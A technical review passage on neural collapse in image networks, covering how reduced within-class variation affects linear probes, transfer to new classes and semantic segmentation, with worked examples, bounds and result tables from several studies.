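A linear probe can separate two subclasses if the difference between them is large compared with the spread inside each, regardless of the distance between the source classes. Suppose that the means of "dog" and "cat" are 10 apart in the first coordinate, and that huskies lie around 0.01 and poodles around −0.01 in the second, each with a standard deviation of 0.002. If cats vary in the same way, the squared-distance ratio is about 0.000004 and fuzziness is zero, so the classes look completely collapsed. But the boundary between huskies and poodles is five standard deviations from either mean, so with normally distributed features a probe misclassifies fewer than one dog in a million.

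Noise can destroy this information. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the second coordinate raises the probe's error to 16%, and a standard deviation of 0.1 raises it to 46%, almost as bad as guessing. The information bound of Sakamoto and Sato, described earlier, implies that with noise of 0.1 in each coordinate, the features carry at most about 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) beyond the class label, whereas identifying one of two equally common breeds takes 0.69 nats.

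Rounding has a similar effect. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in neural network training, represents numbers between 8 and 16 only in steps of 0.0625. If the second coordinate were centred on 10 instead of 0, huskies at 10.01 and poodles at 9.99 would both round to 10.

Multiplying all features by the same number is harmless in itself, because the probe can adjust its weights to compensate. It matters if noise of a fixed size is added afterwards, or if the probe's training penalises large weights. In the example, the probe needs a weight 500 times as large to separate the breeds by the same score difference as the classes, so the usual squared penalty is 250,000 times as high. Even without a penalty, gradient descent learns the breed direction far more slowly than the class direction, because its speed depends on the variance in each direction. A probe can therefore fail even though the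 features contain the breed information.

Rescaling the second coordinate alone would solve this problem. But in real networks, the difference between subclasses is usually spread over many coordinates that also differ between classes. Dividing each coordinate by its overall standard deviation therefore helps little unless one first subtracts the class means or isolates the directions of small variance in some other way. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by clustering each merged class separately.

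### Correlations between units

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto report a result that at first seems to contradict collapse. For each class, they calculated the correlation between every pair of units in a layer across the training images. They summarised this pattern by the strongest set of links that connects all units without forming a loop. Then they randomly split each class's images in half and measured how much the patterns from the two halves differed.

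The networks were fully connected, with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units. The table gives results for the last hidden layer, from initialisation to the end of training, with fuzziness divided by the number of classes. The corrected column leaves out units that were inactive for 20% or more of the classes.

| Dataset | Fuzziness | Growth of the difference between halves | Growth after correction |
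|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 to 0.004 | 81-fold | 63-fold |
| FashionMNIST | 2.85 to 0.002 | 242-fold | 217-fold |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 to 0.034 | 61-fold | 47-fold |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 to 0.0013 | 14-fold | 9.4-fold |

The correlation patterns became more variable within each class while the features collapsed. Both can happen because correlations, like the centred effective rank, do not depend on the size of the variation. A larger difference between the halves means that the pattern depends more on the choice of images.

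This does not show that the remaining variation contains more useful information. A few unusual images could account for most of it, and the two halves would then differ simply because they contain different unusual images. Recovering subclasses, as Yang and colleagues did, tests more directly whether the variation is useful.

The correction was necessary because many units stopped responding to entire classes. By the end of training, 24% to 56% of the units in the last hidden layer were inactive for a typical class. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto set the undefined correlations of these units to zero. On CIFAR-100, the correction left only 161 of the 4,096 units, so that result is the least reliable. All the networks used ReLU and squared error. The experiments don't show whether collapse causes the change in the correlations.

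## When does collapse hurt transfer, and when does it help?

Networks that collapse their source classes more strongly often transfer worse, as in the comparison of nine losses above. Yet networks whose features collapse the *downstream* classes transfer better, and one theory attributes successful transfer to collapse on the source classes. These findings are compatible because collapse helps when the encoder removes differences that the new task can ignore, such as lighting, and hurts when it removes differences that the new task has to detect.

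The earlier example of sideways spread shows the harmful case. Dogs have the features (2, 1) and (2, −1), and cats have (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Suppose the second coordinate is positive for long-haired animals and negative for short-haired ones, and the downstream task is to recognise hair length. With the source labels, the variance is 1 within classes and 4 between them, a squared-distance ratio of 0.25. With the hair labels, the two variances swap roles and the ratio is 4. If training halves the second coordinate, the source ratio falls to 0.0625 and the hair ratio rises to 16. Lowering one ratio raises the other because the variation within the source classes is what separates the hair classes.

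Suppose instead that the second coordinate records lighting and the downstream task is to tell rabbits from foxes. An encoder that has learned to ignore lighting in pictures of dogs and cats will probably also ignore it in pictures of rabbits and foxes. The members of each new class then lie closer together, which makes the classes easier to learn from a few examples.

### How collapse can carry over to new classes

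Galanti and colleagues offer a theory of why collapse can help transfer. They assume that the source and downstream classes are random draws from one large population of classes. An encoder with a small CDNV on many source classes should then also have a small CDNV on new ones, just as a classifier that does well on many training examples usually does well on new examples.

For $l$ source classes, they prove that with high probability

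$$\mathbb{E}\,[V_{\text{new}}]\;\le\;\operatorname{Avg}\,[V_{\text{source}}]+R,$$

where $V_{\text{new}}$ is the CDNV of two random new classes and $R$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt l$. The remainder $R$ also depends on $\Delta$, the smallest distance between the means of any two classes in the population, and grows at least as fast as $1/\Delta^2$ when $\Delta$ gets smaller.

A second result links the CDNV to few-shot accuracy. Suppose that a downstream task has $k$ classes with $n$ labelled examples each, and that a classifier assigns every new image to the nearest class mean. If $V$ is the CDNV of the downstream classes, the expected error is at most

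$$16\,(k-1)\,V\left(1+\frac1n\right).$$

With five classes and five examples of each, the bound on the error is $76.8\,V$, where $V$ is the CDNV. Random guessing is wrong 80% of the time, so the bound is informative only if the CDNV is below about 0.01. If the features of each class spread equally in all directions, the factor $1+1/n$ in the bound becomes $1/p+1/n$, where $p$ is the number of features. With 256 features, the bound is then informative for a CDNV below about 0.06.

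Kothapalli points out two weaknesses in the theory. First, a single pair of classes with nearly the same mean makes the bound useless, even if most downstream tasks are easy. A population that includes dog breeds could easily contain such a pair. A later version of the theory avoids this problem for ReLU networks. Second, the theory assumes that source and downstream classes come from the same population, which is often untrue. "Long-haired" is not the same kind of class as "dog", and car models are not a random sample of ImageNet classes. The poor transfer of collapsed ImageNet features to such datasets therefore doesn't contradict the theory.

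To test the theory, Galanti and colleagues trained wide ResNets and similar networks without residual connections on 5 to 60 randomly chosen classes from datasets such as mini-ImageNet. They then froze the encoder and fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to five images from each of five new classes. During training, the CDNV of the source classes fell on both training and test images. Networks trained on more source classes had a lower CDNV on the new classes and higher few-shot accuracy, as the theory predicts.

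But the networks trained on more classes also had a *higher* CDNV on their source classes, because separating many classes is harder than separating a few. So the networks that collapsed less on their source classes transferred better. This is consistent with the theory, because adding source classes can reduce $R$ by more than it raises the source CDNV. The source CDNV alone is therefore a poor way to compare networks trained on different numbers of classes.

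Longer training did not always help either. On mini-ImageNet, the networks from epochs 90 to 100 averaged 72.4% five-shot accuracy. Choosing the network with the best source test accuracy from the first 60 epochs raised this to 74.7%. Galanti and colleagues stopped early to avoid overfitting to the source images and classes.

### More classes or more images per class?

In these experiments, a network trained on more classes presumably also saw more images, which could explain part of its advantage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) separate the effect of class count from that of image count by fixing the total number of images in *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*. They trained ResNet-18s on subsets of ImageNet with $K$ classes and $n$ images per class, then fitted linear probes on six downstream datasets. For a given total $N=Kn$, the best results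 came from an intermediate number of classes.

They explain this with an upper bound on the downstream error of the form

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt n}+\frac{B}{\sqrt K}+\frac{C}{\sqrt N}+D.$$

The first term is large if the network sees too few images of each class, and the second if it sees too few classes. The constants depend on the source data and the downstream task but not on $N$. Substituting $n=N/K$ and minimising over $K$ gives

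$$K^*=\frac BA\sqrt N,\qquad \frac{K^*}{n^*}=\frac{B^2}{A^2}.$$

The best ratio of classes to images per class is thus the same for every dataset size, so researchers can estimate it from small experiments. Zhang and colleagues estimated it using source sets of 5,000 images, then used the result to choose the number of classes for a set of 50,000. The table compares the outcome with that of using all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

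| Downstream dataset | Predicted best number of classes | Error with that number | Error with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 190 | 26.3% | 29.2% |
| Aircraft | 168 | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| Flowers | 296 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Indoor scenes (MIT67) | 163 | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Human actions (Stanford40) | 134 | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) | 158 | 60.2% | 65.0% |

Using the predicted numbers of classes reduced the error by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and by 1.8 points in a second test with 100,000 images. A search over several numbers of classes gave similar errors, so the exact number matters little. The full ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images, far more than any set in these tests. If the rule also holds at that size, the best number of classes would be between about 680 and 1,500, depending on the task, and the usual 1,000 would be a reasonable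 choice.

The trade-off arises because adding a class means using fewer images of the others. Dividing the same images into finer classes avoids it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by clustering a fixed set of images and using the clusters as labels. Downstream error tended to fall as the number of clusters rose.

Label granularity can explain this, because finer labels reward the encoder for keeping differences between images that coarser labels group together. But making labels ever finer may not keep improving transfer. If every image were its own class, the task would resemble self-supervised contrastive learning, and in the contrastive experiments above, a mixture with moderate within-class variance transferred better than training without labels. Zhang and colleagues' results also don't show directly that finer labels reduced collapse, because they varied the diversity of the data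 and didn't measure the features.

### Collapse on the downstream classes

*Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead measures collapse with the labels of the downstream task. It computes fuzziness on the downstream training images, divides it by the number of classes, and compares the result with the test accuracy of a linear probe. Across publicly available ResNets, DenseNets and MobileNets trained on ImageNet, lower downstream fuzziness went with higher accuracy. The same relation held across the layers of a single ResNet-34 and of a single vision transformer when the downstream dataset was CIFAR-10.

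This relation is unsurprising, because when downstream fuzziness is low, a linear classifier can, almost by definition, separate the downstream classes. For the VCI, which is derived from the best regression loss, the link is exact. The correlation therefore does little to explain why an encoder transfers well, but it can be used to choose between encoders or layers without setting aside labelled images for testing.

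The probe's training accuracy does not always predict its test accuracy. Li and colleagues applied the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to several datasets. Test accuracy correlated with fuzziness on the training images but showed no clear relation to training accuracy. However, this test compares datasets for one encoder, so it shows which datasets are easy for CLIP, but not whether fuzziness would identify the best of several encoders.

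Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of data augmentation or adversarial training (training on images perturbed to cause errors). Fuzziness on CIFAR-10 predicted how well these networks transferred to datasets of aircraft, textures and pets. Fuzziness measured on those three datasets predicted it less well, which is harder to explain. They suggest that the measure becomes insensitive when its values are large. In this experiment, low fuzziness on CIFAR-10 may have been a general sign of a good encoder rather than a measure of how well the encoder separated the new task's classes.

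The relation can also fail to hold once training changes the encoder. Li and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning works best when it makes the downstream training features as collapsed as possible. They propose fine-tuning one block of layers and adding its output directly to the penultimate features. The table compares this method with a linear probe and full fine-tuning, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

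| Dataset | Fuzziness: probe | One block | Full | Accuracy: probe | One block | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 18.40 | 2.40 | 0.06 | 65.4% | 79.0% | 79.6% |
| Aircraft | 19.84 | 1.23 | 0.25 | 44.8% | 72.6% | 83.5% |
| Textures | 3.54 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 68.9% | 73.5% | 75.2% |
| Pets | 1.49 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 90.9% | 92.1% | 86.3% |

On the first three datasets, more collapse goes with higher accuracy. On Pets, full fine-tuning collapses the classes most but is 4.6 points less accurate than the probe. Fine-tuning probably overfits here, since a large network can collapse almost any training set, even one with random labels. Low fuzziness on the downstream training images is good evidence of how well a frozen encoder transfers, because the encoder was not trained on their labels. After fine-tuning, it may only show that the network has fitted those labels.

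### Collapse on the source classes

Source fuzziness has a less regular relation to transfer. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, measured the fuzziness of the penultimate features on the training images and fitted probes on CIFAR-10. Squared error gave a fuzziness of 0.001 and a probe accuracy of 54.0%, and cross-entropy gave 0.77 and 71.2%. Supervised contrastive training gave 2.99 and 79.5% with a two-layer projector, but 0.79 and 69.9% with a linear projector, close to the values for cross-entropy.

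Among ResNet-50s that differed in augmentation and adversarial training, higher source fuzziness went with better transfer to CIFAR-10 only up to a value of about 1.0. When Li and colleagues instead varied the number of projector layers, the relation still held above 2.0, so there is no fixed value of source fuzziness to aim for.

More variation within classes doesn't always improve transfer. An untrained network's features vary greatly within each class, but they transfer badly because the encoder hasn't learned to separate anything. Fuzziness is the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between class means, so it can rise because the members of each class spread out or because the class means move closer together. The first change may preserve details that a new task needs, while the second can mean that the encoder has learned less. Li and colleagues suggest that transfer depends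 on a balance between the two spreads, which a single ratio cannot capture.

The best amount of source collapse also depends on how similar the source and downstream tasks are. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*, divided ImageNet into 652 source classes, mostly living things, and 348 downstream classes of man-made objects such as tools and vehicles. They trained a ResNet-50 with cross-entropy on the source classes, froze its features at different epochs, and trained linear classifiers on them for the downstream classes. Accuracy on the downstream classes rose until about epoch 210 and then fell, while the source classes kept collapsing.

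Wang and colleagues measure collapse as the average squared distance between class means divided by the average variance within classes. Higher values mean more collapse, and with many equally large classes the measure is about 2 divided by the squared-distance ratio. They derive a threshold beyond which further collapse on the source classes makes the downstream classes less separable. The threshold is lower when the source and downstream feature distributions differ more, so less collapse is enough to hurt transfer to less similar tasks.

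This fits the nine-loss comparison, in which moderately greater collapse hurt transfer to Cars but not to Pets, most of whose breeds are also ImageNet classes. In coarse-to-fine transfer, the images can be the same as in the source task, but every distinction the probe has to make lies within a source class. Whether collapse does harm therefore depends on how the new labels divide the images as well as on how similar the images are to those in the source task.

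### Which directions have to collapse?

A frozen encoder can do well on a downstream task without its features collapsing in every direction. The directional CDNV alone limits a classifier's error when the class means are known, but total spread also matters when they have to be estimated from a few examples.

Luthra and colleagues separate the two effects in a bound for $m$ labelled examples per class. For two classes with equal variance, it is

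$$\text{error}\le 4\tilde V+\left(\sqrt{\frac{4V^2+V}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac Vm}+\sqrt{E}\right)^2,$$

where $\tilde V$ is the directional CDNV and $V$ the ordinary CDNV, without the factor of 2 in its denominator. The term $E$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/m^2$ and is usually small. The bound requires at least ten examples per class.

When $\tilde V=0.03$ and $V=2$, the total spread is large but little of it lies along the line between the means. With ten examples per class, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. It falls to about 47% with 100 examples and 19% with 500, and approaches 12% as the number grows. A larger total spread therefore increases the number of labelled examples needed to bring the bound near its limit, but doesn't change the limit. This dependence on total spread connects the result to the few-shot bound of Galanti and colleagues, which includes variation in all directions.

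Luthra and colleagues compared their bound with the measured error of frozen self-supervised encoders, including CLIP, on pairs of mini-ImageNet classes. With a moderate number of examples, the bound fell below the 50% error of guessing and followed the measured error closely. An earlier bound based on the directional CDNV stayed above 50%.

As in the earlier example with four image properties, a network can have a small directional CDNV for many tasks at once by using a different direction for each. Luthra and colleagues prove that it must do so when the labels are independent. Suppose that half of all images show squares and half circles, that half of each shape are red and half blue, and that the class means are equally far apart for both properties. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the shape direction and the colour direction. If the two directions overlap, the difference between red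 and blue adds variation within each shape along the shape direction. This added variance is on average at least $\rho^2/4$ times the squared distance between the class means. It cannot exceed the total variance in that direction, so

$$|\rho|\le 2\sqrt{\tilde V},$$

where $\tilde V$ is the larger of the directional CDNVs of the two shapes. With a value of 0.01, the directions must be at least 78 degrees apart.

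During self-supervised training of a ResNet-18 on synthetic images that varied in colour, background, shape and size, the directions for different properties went from partly aligned to nearly perpendicular. With this arrangement, collapse harms a colour task only when the variation in the colour direction becomes too small to use. The proof doesn't cover dog breeds, however, because a breed label depends on the species label.

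### Does collapse itself cause worse transfer?

Most of this evidence is correlational. Li and colleagues compared public networks with different architectures, Galanti and colleagues compared networks trained on different numbers of source classes, and Hui and colleagues compared snapshots taken after different lengths of training. Each of these differences could affect transfer in ways unrelated to collapse.

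Experiments that change one part of the training method give stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues placed a two-layer projector between the encoder and the classifier during ordinary cross-entropy training, then removed it afterwards. This made the encoder's features vary more within the source classes. In the transfer from living things to objects, the projector raised accuracy from 55.9% to 63.1% after 100 epochs of training and from 54.4% to 64.1% after 300. Longer training lowered accuracy without the projector but raised it with one.

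Wang and colleagues also trained networks on all of ImageNet and tested them on twelve datasets, including satellite images, crop diseases and chest X-rays. The projector raised the mean accuracy of linear probes from 75.9% to 81.7%. When they instead fine-tuned the whole network on just 1,000 training images, the projector raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 71.7%. Much of its advantage disappeared once the encoder could adapt to the new task. The nine-loss comparison showed the same pattern.

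Besides reducing collapse, the projector made the individual features less correlated with one another, lowering the average absolute correlation after 300 epochs from 0.087 to 0.034, and mixed the features of source and downstream classes more thoroughly. Either change could contribute to the better transfer. Xu and Liu's penalty on the similarity between members of a class increases within-class variation more directly, but with it transfer got worse even as the total spread grew.

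After training, we can change collapse alone, at least as some measures define it. For example, dividing the second coordinate of the dog and cat features by ten lowers the squared-distance ratio of the source classes from 0.25 to 0.0025. But a linear probe can still use small variation if noise doesn't hide it and nothing penalises large weights, so a low ratio by itself need not harm transfer.

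## What does reduced within-class variation do to segmentation?

Features can lose within-class variation both before and during segmentation training. A segmentation network usually starts from a backbone, an encoder pre-trained on another task, and a backbone that has lost variation may lack details that segmentation needs. Supervised backbones do worse than self-supervised ones in some comparisons, but hardly any of these isolate the effect of within-class variation. During segmentation training, the features of pixels in the same class can also collapse. Papers report small gains from several methods that make each class's features more compact, and from one that represents each class by several compact clusters.

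### Classifying every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as "dog", "sofa" or "wall" to every pixel of an image. An encoder produces a feature vector for each position on a grid, and a final layer classifies each vector, usually with softmax and cross-entropy. Most of the earlier definitions therefore apply, with pixels in place of images.

The standard score is mean intersection-over-union (mIoU). The score for each class is the number of pixels that have this class in both the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the number that have it in at least one of them. mIoU is the average over classes, so rare classes count as much as frequent ones. Suppose an image has 20 dog pixels and 80 background pixels, and the network finds 16 of the dog pixels but also labels 4 background pixels as dog. The score for "dog" is $16/(16+4+4)\approx 0.67$, the score for the background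 is $76/(76+4+4)\approx0.90$, and the mean is about 0.79. A network that labelled everything as background would classify 80% of the pixels correctly, but its mIoU would be only 0.40.

An object detection model predicts a box around each object, and an instance segmentation model predicts each object's outline. The usual score for both is average precision (AP), which counts a prediction as correct only if it overlaps enough with the true box or outline.

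### Image labels and pixel labels

An image label applies to the whole picture, so when a backbone trains on a photograph labelled "dog", the sofa behind the dog also counts as "dog". The difference between dog and sofa is then within-class variation for the backbone but between-class variation for the segmentation network. Segmentation can therefore require varied features from the backbone and compact classes at the final layer. The network has to separate dog pixels from sofa pixels, but it doesn't need to separate dog pixels from each other unless a later task involves breeds or body parts.

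The usual measures of collapse can miss the variation that segmentation needs. In a ResNet, the penultimate features are an average over all image positions. Suppose that in every dog photograph half of the positions have the features (2, 1), for the dog, and half have (2, −1), for the background. In cat photographs the corresponding features are (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Every dog photograph then averages to (2, 0) and every cat photograph to (−2, 0), so fuzziness, the CDNV and the VCI all indicate complete collapse, even though the second coordinate perfectly separates animals from background before averaging.

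Whether training preserves such differences depends on more than the loss. If the penultimate vector $h$ is the average of position vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$, then

$$\nabla_{z_j}\ell=\frac1m\nabla_h\ell\quad\text{for every position } j.$$

If the position vectors can move freely, the loss moves them all by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences between them. A penalty on their squared lengths then removes these differences, just as it removes differences between examples in the unconstrained features model. Like that model, the argument leaves out the layers that compute the features. It gives a reason to expect dog and sofa positions to become more alike when training uses image labels, but doesn't show how large this effect is in real backbones.

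### Supervised and contrastive backbones

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) made the best-known comparison in *What makes instance discrimination good for transfer learning?* They pre-trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 200 epochs, using either cross-entropy or MoCo-v2, a self-supervised contrastive method. They also devised an exemplar loss, which uses the labels but doesn't explicitly pull members of a class together. They then fine-tuned all layers on Pascal VOC and COCO, which contain everyday objects, and on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes.

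| Pre-training | VOC detection (AP) | COCO detection (AP) | COCO instance segmentation (AP) | Cityscapes segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 46.2 | 38.9 | 33.9 | 78.8 |
| MoCo-v2 | 48.5 | 38.7 | 34.0 | 78.6 |
| Exemplar loss | 48.8 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 78.8 |

The three backbones hardly differ on segmentation. Cross-entropy is clearly worse only on VOC detection, and even there its score depends on augmentation. The supervised backbone reached 43.4 AP with random flips alone, compared with 46.4 with the best combination of crops and colour changes. MoCo-v2 depended on augmentation much more, and fell to 32.3 AP with flips alone.

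Labels hurt transfer more when they had little to do with the downstream task. Pre-training on Places with scene labels gave 39.1 AP on VOC, while MoCo-v2 reached 46.7 from the same images. On Cityscapes, the scores were 77.6 and 78.8 mIoU. With faces labelled by identity, the gap was 7.8 points on VOC and 0.3 on Cityscapes. This fits the earlier finding that less collapse is enough to hurt transfer when the source and downstream tasks are less similar.

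Zhao, Wu and colleagues also examined the supervised backbone's errors. On VOC, it trailed the contrastive backbone by more when a box had to overlap the object by 75% than when 50% was enough, and a larger share of its errors came from badly placed boxes. They also reconstructed images from the final $7\times7$ grid of features by optimising an image until its features matched those of the original. Contrastive features gave fairly complete images, while supervised features lost large regions. The researchers suggest that the supervised network attends mainly to the most distinctive parts of an object. Such a loss would harm segmentation, but the reconstructions are only examples and don't measure within-class variation.

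### How much of the gap comes from within-class variation?

Zhao, Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness of supervised pre-training to the pull between members of a class, and offer the exemplar loss as evidence. For two views of image $i$ with vectors $q_i$ and $k_i$, this loss is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_i/\tau)}{\exp(q_i\cdot k_i/\tau)+\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\tau)}.$$

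This loss differs from the MoCo loss only in leaving other images of the same class out of the denominator. It therefore doesn't push apart the features of two images of the same class, such as two dogs, which probably reduces within-class variation. Results were still slightly better than MoCo's on all four tasks, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that more variation is always better.

The exemplar loss doesn't rule out collapse either. If both views of every image have the same features, the loss depends only on the cosines between images of different classes. The bound used earlier for supervised contrastive learning implies that the average of these cosines is lowest when every class is a single point. With enough dimensions, the arrangement with the lowest loss is fully collapsed, although no term in the loss directly pulls two images of dogs together. Real training may stop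 far from this optimum.

MoCo-v2 also differs from ordinary cross-entropy training in having a two-layer projector between its encoder and its loss. The first version of MoCo lacks this projector, and the exemplar loss built on that version reached 47.2 AP on VOC and 78.9 mIoU on Cityscapes, only 1.0 and 0.1 points above cross-entropy.

The projector experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to isolating within-class variation, although the projector also changed other properties of the features. Adding the projector to ordinary supervised training improved detection on COCO by 0.8 AP. This small effect fits the evidence that the choice of loss mainly changes late layers, which fine-tuning can rebuild. Lee and colleagues likewise found that preventing class collapse had almost no benefit for fine-tuned detection.

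*A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (2021), whose tests include detection on COCO and VOC, reports that adding a self-supervised contrastive loss to a supervised one improves transfer. It attributes this to contrastive features containing more low-level and mid-level information, such as textures and parts. Such information is related to within-class variation but distinct from it, since an encoder could keep the texture of every image and still place all dogs close together.

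### Newer backbones

The gap looks much larger in recent comparisons, but the models they compare differ in more than the loss. *LUMA* (Nauen, Billimoria et al., 2026) attached the same small segmentation head to vision transformers from eleven pre-training schemes and trained them all with the same recipe. EVA-02, which learns by filling in masked parts of images, did best on ADE20K (150 object and background classes), where its ViT-L model reached 59.1 mIoU. DINOv3, a self-supervised method in which the network learns from its own earlier predictions, did best on Cityscapes and COCO.

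The supervised scheme, DeiT III, was the clear outlier. A linear probe on its features reached 81.8% accuracy on ImageNet, higher than for CLIP or a plain masked autoencoder, but it scored about 8 points lower on segmentation than the overall trend would predict from that accuracy. The points are mIoU on ADE20K and panoptic quality on COCO, which combines how well a model recognises objects and regions with how well it outlines them.

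The experiment holds the segmentation head and recipe fixed, but the pre-trained models differ in both training data and objective. CLIP also fell below the trend, even though it learns from captions instead of class labels, so within-class collapse can't be the whole explanation. Nauen and colleagues give the broader explanation that both kinds of training favor features that identify the image as a whole, while segmentation also requires information about what is in each part of the image.

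Results on pre-training without labels support this. *Beyond the Encoder* (2025) reports that self-supervised methods with a loss for individual positions or regions do better on detection and segmentation than those that compare only whole images. None of these methods uses class labels, but they differ in how much spatial detail they preserve. Comparing a supervised backbone with DINOv3 therefore mixes the effect of labels with the effect of training on local detail.

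The ranking has also changed over time. Goldblum, Souri and colleagues found supervised backbones best in their 2023 comparison, *Battle of the Backbones*. Nauen and colleagues attribute the later reversal to progress in self-supervised training. If collapse under supervision were the main reason supervised backbones now trail, they should already have trailed in 2023.

Changes to supervised training can also improve segmentation. *Intra-class Patch Swap for Self-Distillation* (2025) swaps patches between images of the same class and trains the network partly on its own predictions. Its segmentation scores were 2.79 points higher on VOC and 2.17 points higher on Cityscapes than those of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary labels. The method changes both the images and the training targets, so the gains can't be attributed to a change in within-class variation.

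There is little direct evidence on backbones. None of these comparisons varies only the spread within source classes, measures that spread at individual positions and then tests segmentation. They show that the pre-training objective can matter a great deal, but not how much of its effect comes from within-class collapse.

### Class centres in segmentation networks

In a segmentation network, neural collapse means that the features of all pixels in a class approach one vector and the class means form a simplex ETF. *Understanding Imbalanced Semantic Segmentation Through Neural Collapse* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tested for the simplex ETF. It compared a ResNet-101 trained to classify CIFAR-100 images with segmentation networks trained on ADE20K, COCO-Stuff164K and two 3D room-scan datasets, ScanNet-v2 and ScanNet200.

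Zhong and colleagues measured the cosines between class means in segmentation and image classification. Late in training, the cosines deviated from the simplex ETF value, $-1/(C-1)$, two to three times as much on average in segmentation as in classification, and they varied more from pair to pair. This result concerns NC2. It does not show how far the pixels of each class collapse, because Zhong and colleagues did not measure the spread of pixels around the class means.

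The uneven centres have two proposed explanations. The first is that classes occur together. For example, a pillow is usually on a bed, and a classifier can benefit from reflecting such relations. Fixing the final layer as a simplex ETF, which works well for image classification, lowered mIoU from 44.5 to 43.6 on ADE20K and from 27.8 to 26.5 on ScanNet200. The second is class imbalance. Walls and floors cover far more pixels than lamps, so they dominate the gradients, and the weight vectors of rare classes can end up pointing in similar directions.

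Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments don't separate them. A segmentation network may also fit its training pixels less closely than a classifier fits CIFAR-100, which could by itself leave the centres uneven.

### The center-collapse regularizer

Zhong and colleagues leave the pixel classifier free to learn and add a second loss that spreads out the class centres. Let $\bar\mu_c$ be the mean feature of all pixels of class $c$ in the training input, and let $w_1^*,\dots,w_C^*$ be fixed vectors that form a simplex ETF. The center-collapse regularizer (CeCo) is the cross-entropy loss for classifying the centres with these vectors:

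$$\mathcal L_{\text{centre}}=-\sum_c\log\frac{\exp(\langle w_c^*,\bar\mu_c\rangle)}{\sum_k\exp(\langle w_k^*,\bar\mu_c\rangle)}.$$

Each class contributes one centre, however many pixels it covers. This reduces the ratio between the most and least frequent classes by a factor of nearly 3 on ADE20K and nearly 60 on ScanNet200. The extra loss and its fixed vectors are used only during training, so the trained network runs no slower.

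Despite its name, the regularizer doesn't directly make the pixels of a class more alike. If class $c$ has $n_c$ pixels and $q_k$ is the probability of class $k$ for its centre, the gradient on each of these pixels is

$$\frac1{n_c}\sum_k q_k\,(w_k^*-w_c^*).$$

The features of every pixel in a class move by the same amount, so the difference between the features of a car's wheel and its door doesn't change. Within-class variation can still shrink relative to the distance between classes, because the class centres move apart. Any other effect on within-class variation has to come through the encoder's shared weights.

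The regularizer helps rare classes most. The table gives mIoU without and with it, for classes grouped by frequency. The ADE20K networks are DeepLabV3+ models.

| Dataset and backbone | Frequent | Common | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, ResNet-50 | 67.7 to 67.7 | 48.3 to 48.7 | 36.4 to 39.0 | 44.9 to 46.4 |
| ADE20K, ResNet-101 | 68.7 to 68.8 | 49.0 to 49.4 | 38.4 to 40.9 | 46.4 to 48.0 |
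| ScanNet200, MinkowskiNet | 48.3 to 51.2 | 19.1 to 22.9 | 7.9 to 17.1 | 25.1 to 30.3 |

The gain on ScanNet200 looks larger than it is because it is measured from a baseline of 25.1. Zhong and colleagues use a stronger baseline of 27.8 in their ablation, and the regularizer adds 2.5 points to it. Their record on the test set, 34.0 against a previous best of 27.2, also relies on a different segmentation loss and on combining three models. A single model reached 31.7. On COCO-Stuff164K, seven of eight networks gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points, and the other gained 6.4.

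In Zhong and colleagues' experiments on ADE20K, the extra loss raised mIoU from 44.5 to 45.7 when the vectors for the class centres were fixed, but lowered it to 43.7 when they were learned. Averaging pixels into centres is therefore not enough to produce the benefit. An even arrangement of the centres seems to help rare classes, but these experiments don't test whether pixels should lie close to their centre.

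### One centre or several

Other methods reduce the spread directly. *CAR* (2022) penalises the squared distance between each pixel's features and the centre of its class, much like center loss for images, and reports higher accuracy. The argument is that more compact classes have a wider gap between them. Reducing spread along the line between two class centres does widen the gap, but the penalty also removes sideways spread, which doesn't affect the gap.

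A single centre can describe a varied class poorly. The class "person", for example, includes faces, coats and shoes, which look very different. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation*, therefore represent each class by several prototypes. Each prototype is a running average of the features in one cluster of the class's pixels. The network assigns each pixel to the class of the prototype with the highest cosine similarity.

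During training, an online clustering step divides the pixels of each class among its prototypes in roughly equal shares. One added loss pulls every pixel towards its own prototype and pushes it away from all other prototypes, including those of the same class. A second loss makes each cluster more compact. It is $(1-\langle z,p\rangle)^2$ for a pixel with normalised features $z$ and prototype $p$. The method keeps variation between the clusters of a class while reducing it inside them.

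For example, suppose faces have the features (0.8, 0.6) and coats (0.8, −0.6). Their centre lies in the direction (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.8 with both. If this were the only prototype, the second loss would be 0.04 for every pixel and would reach zero only if faces and coats merged. With a separate prototype for each, the loss is zero even though the clusters are 74 degrees apart and the within-class variance is 0.36.

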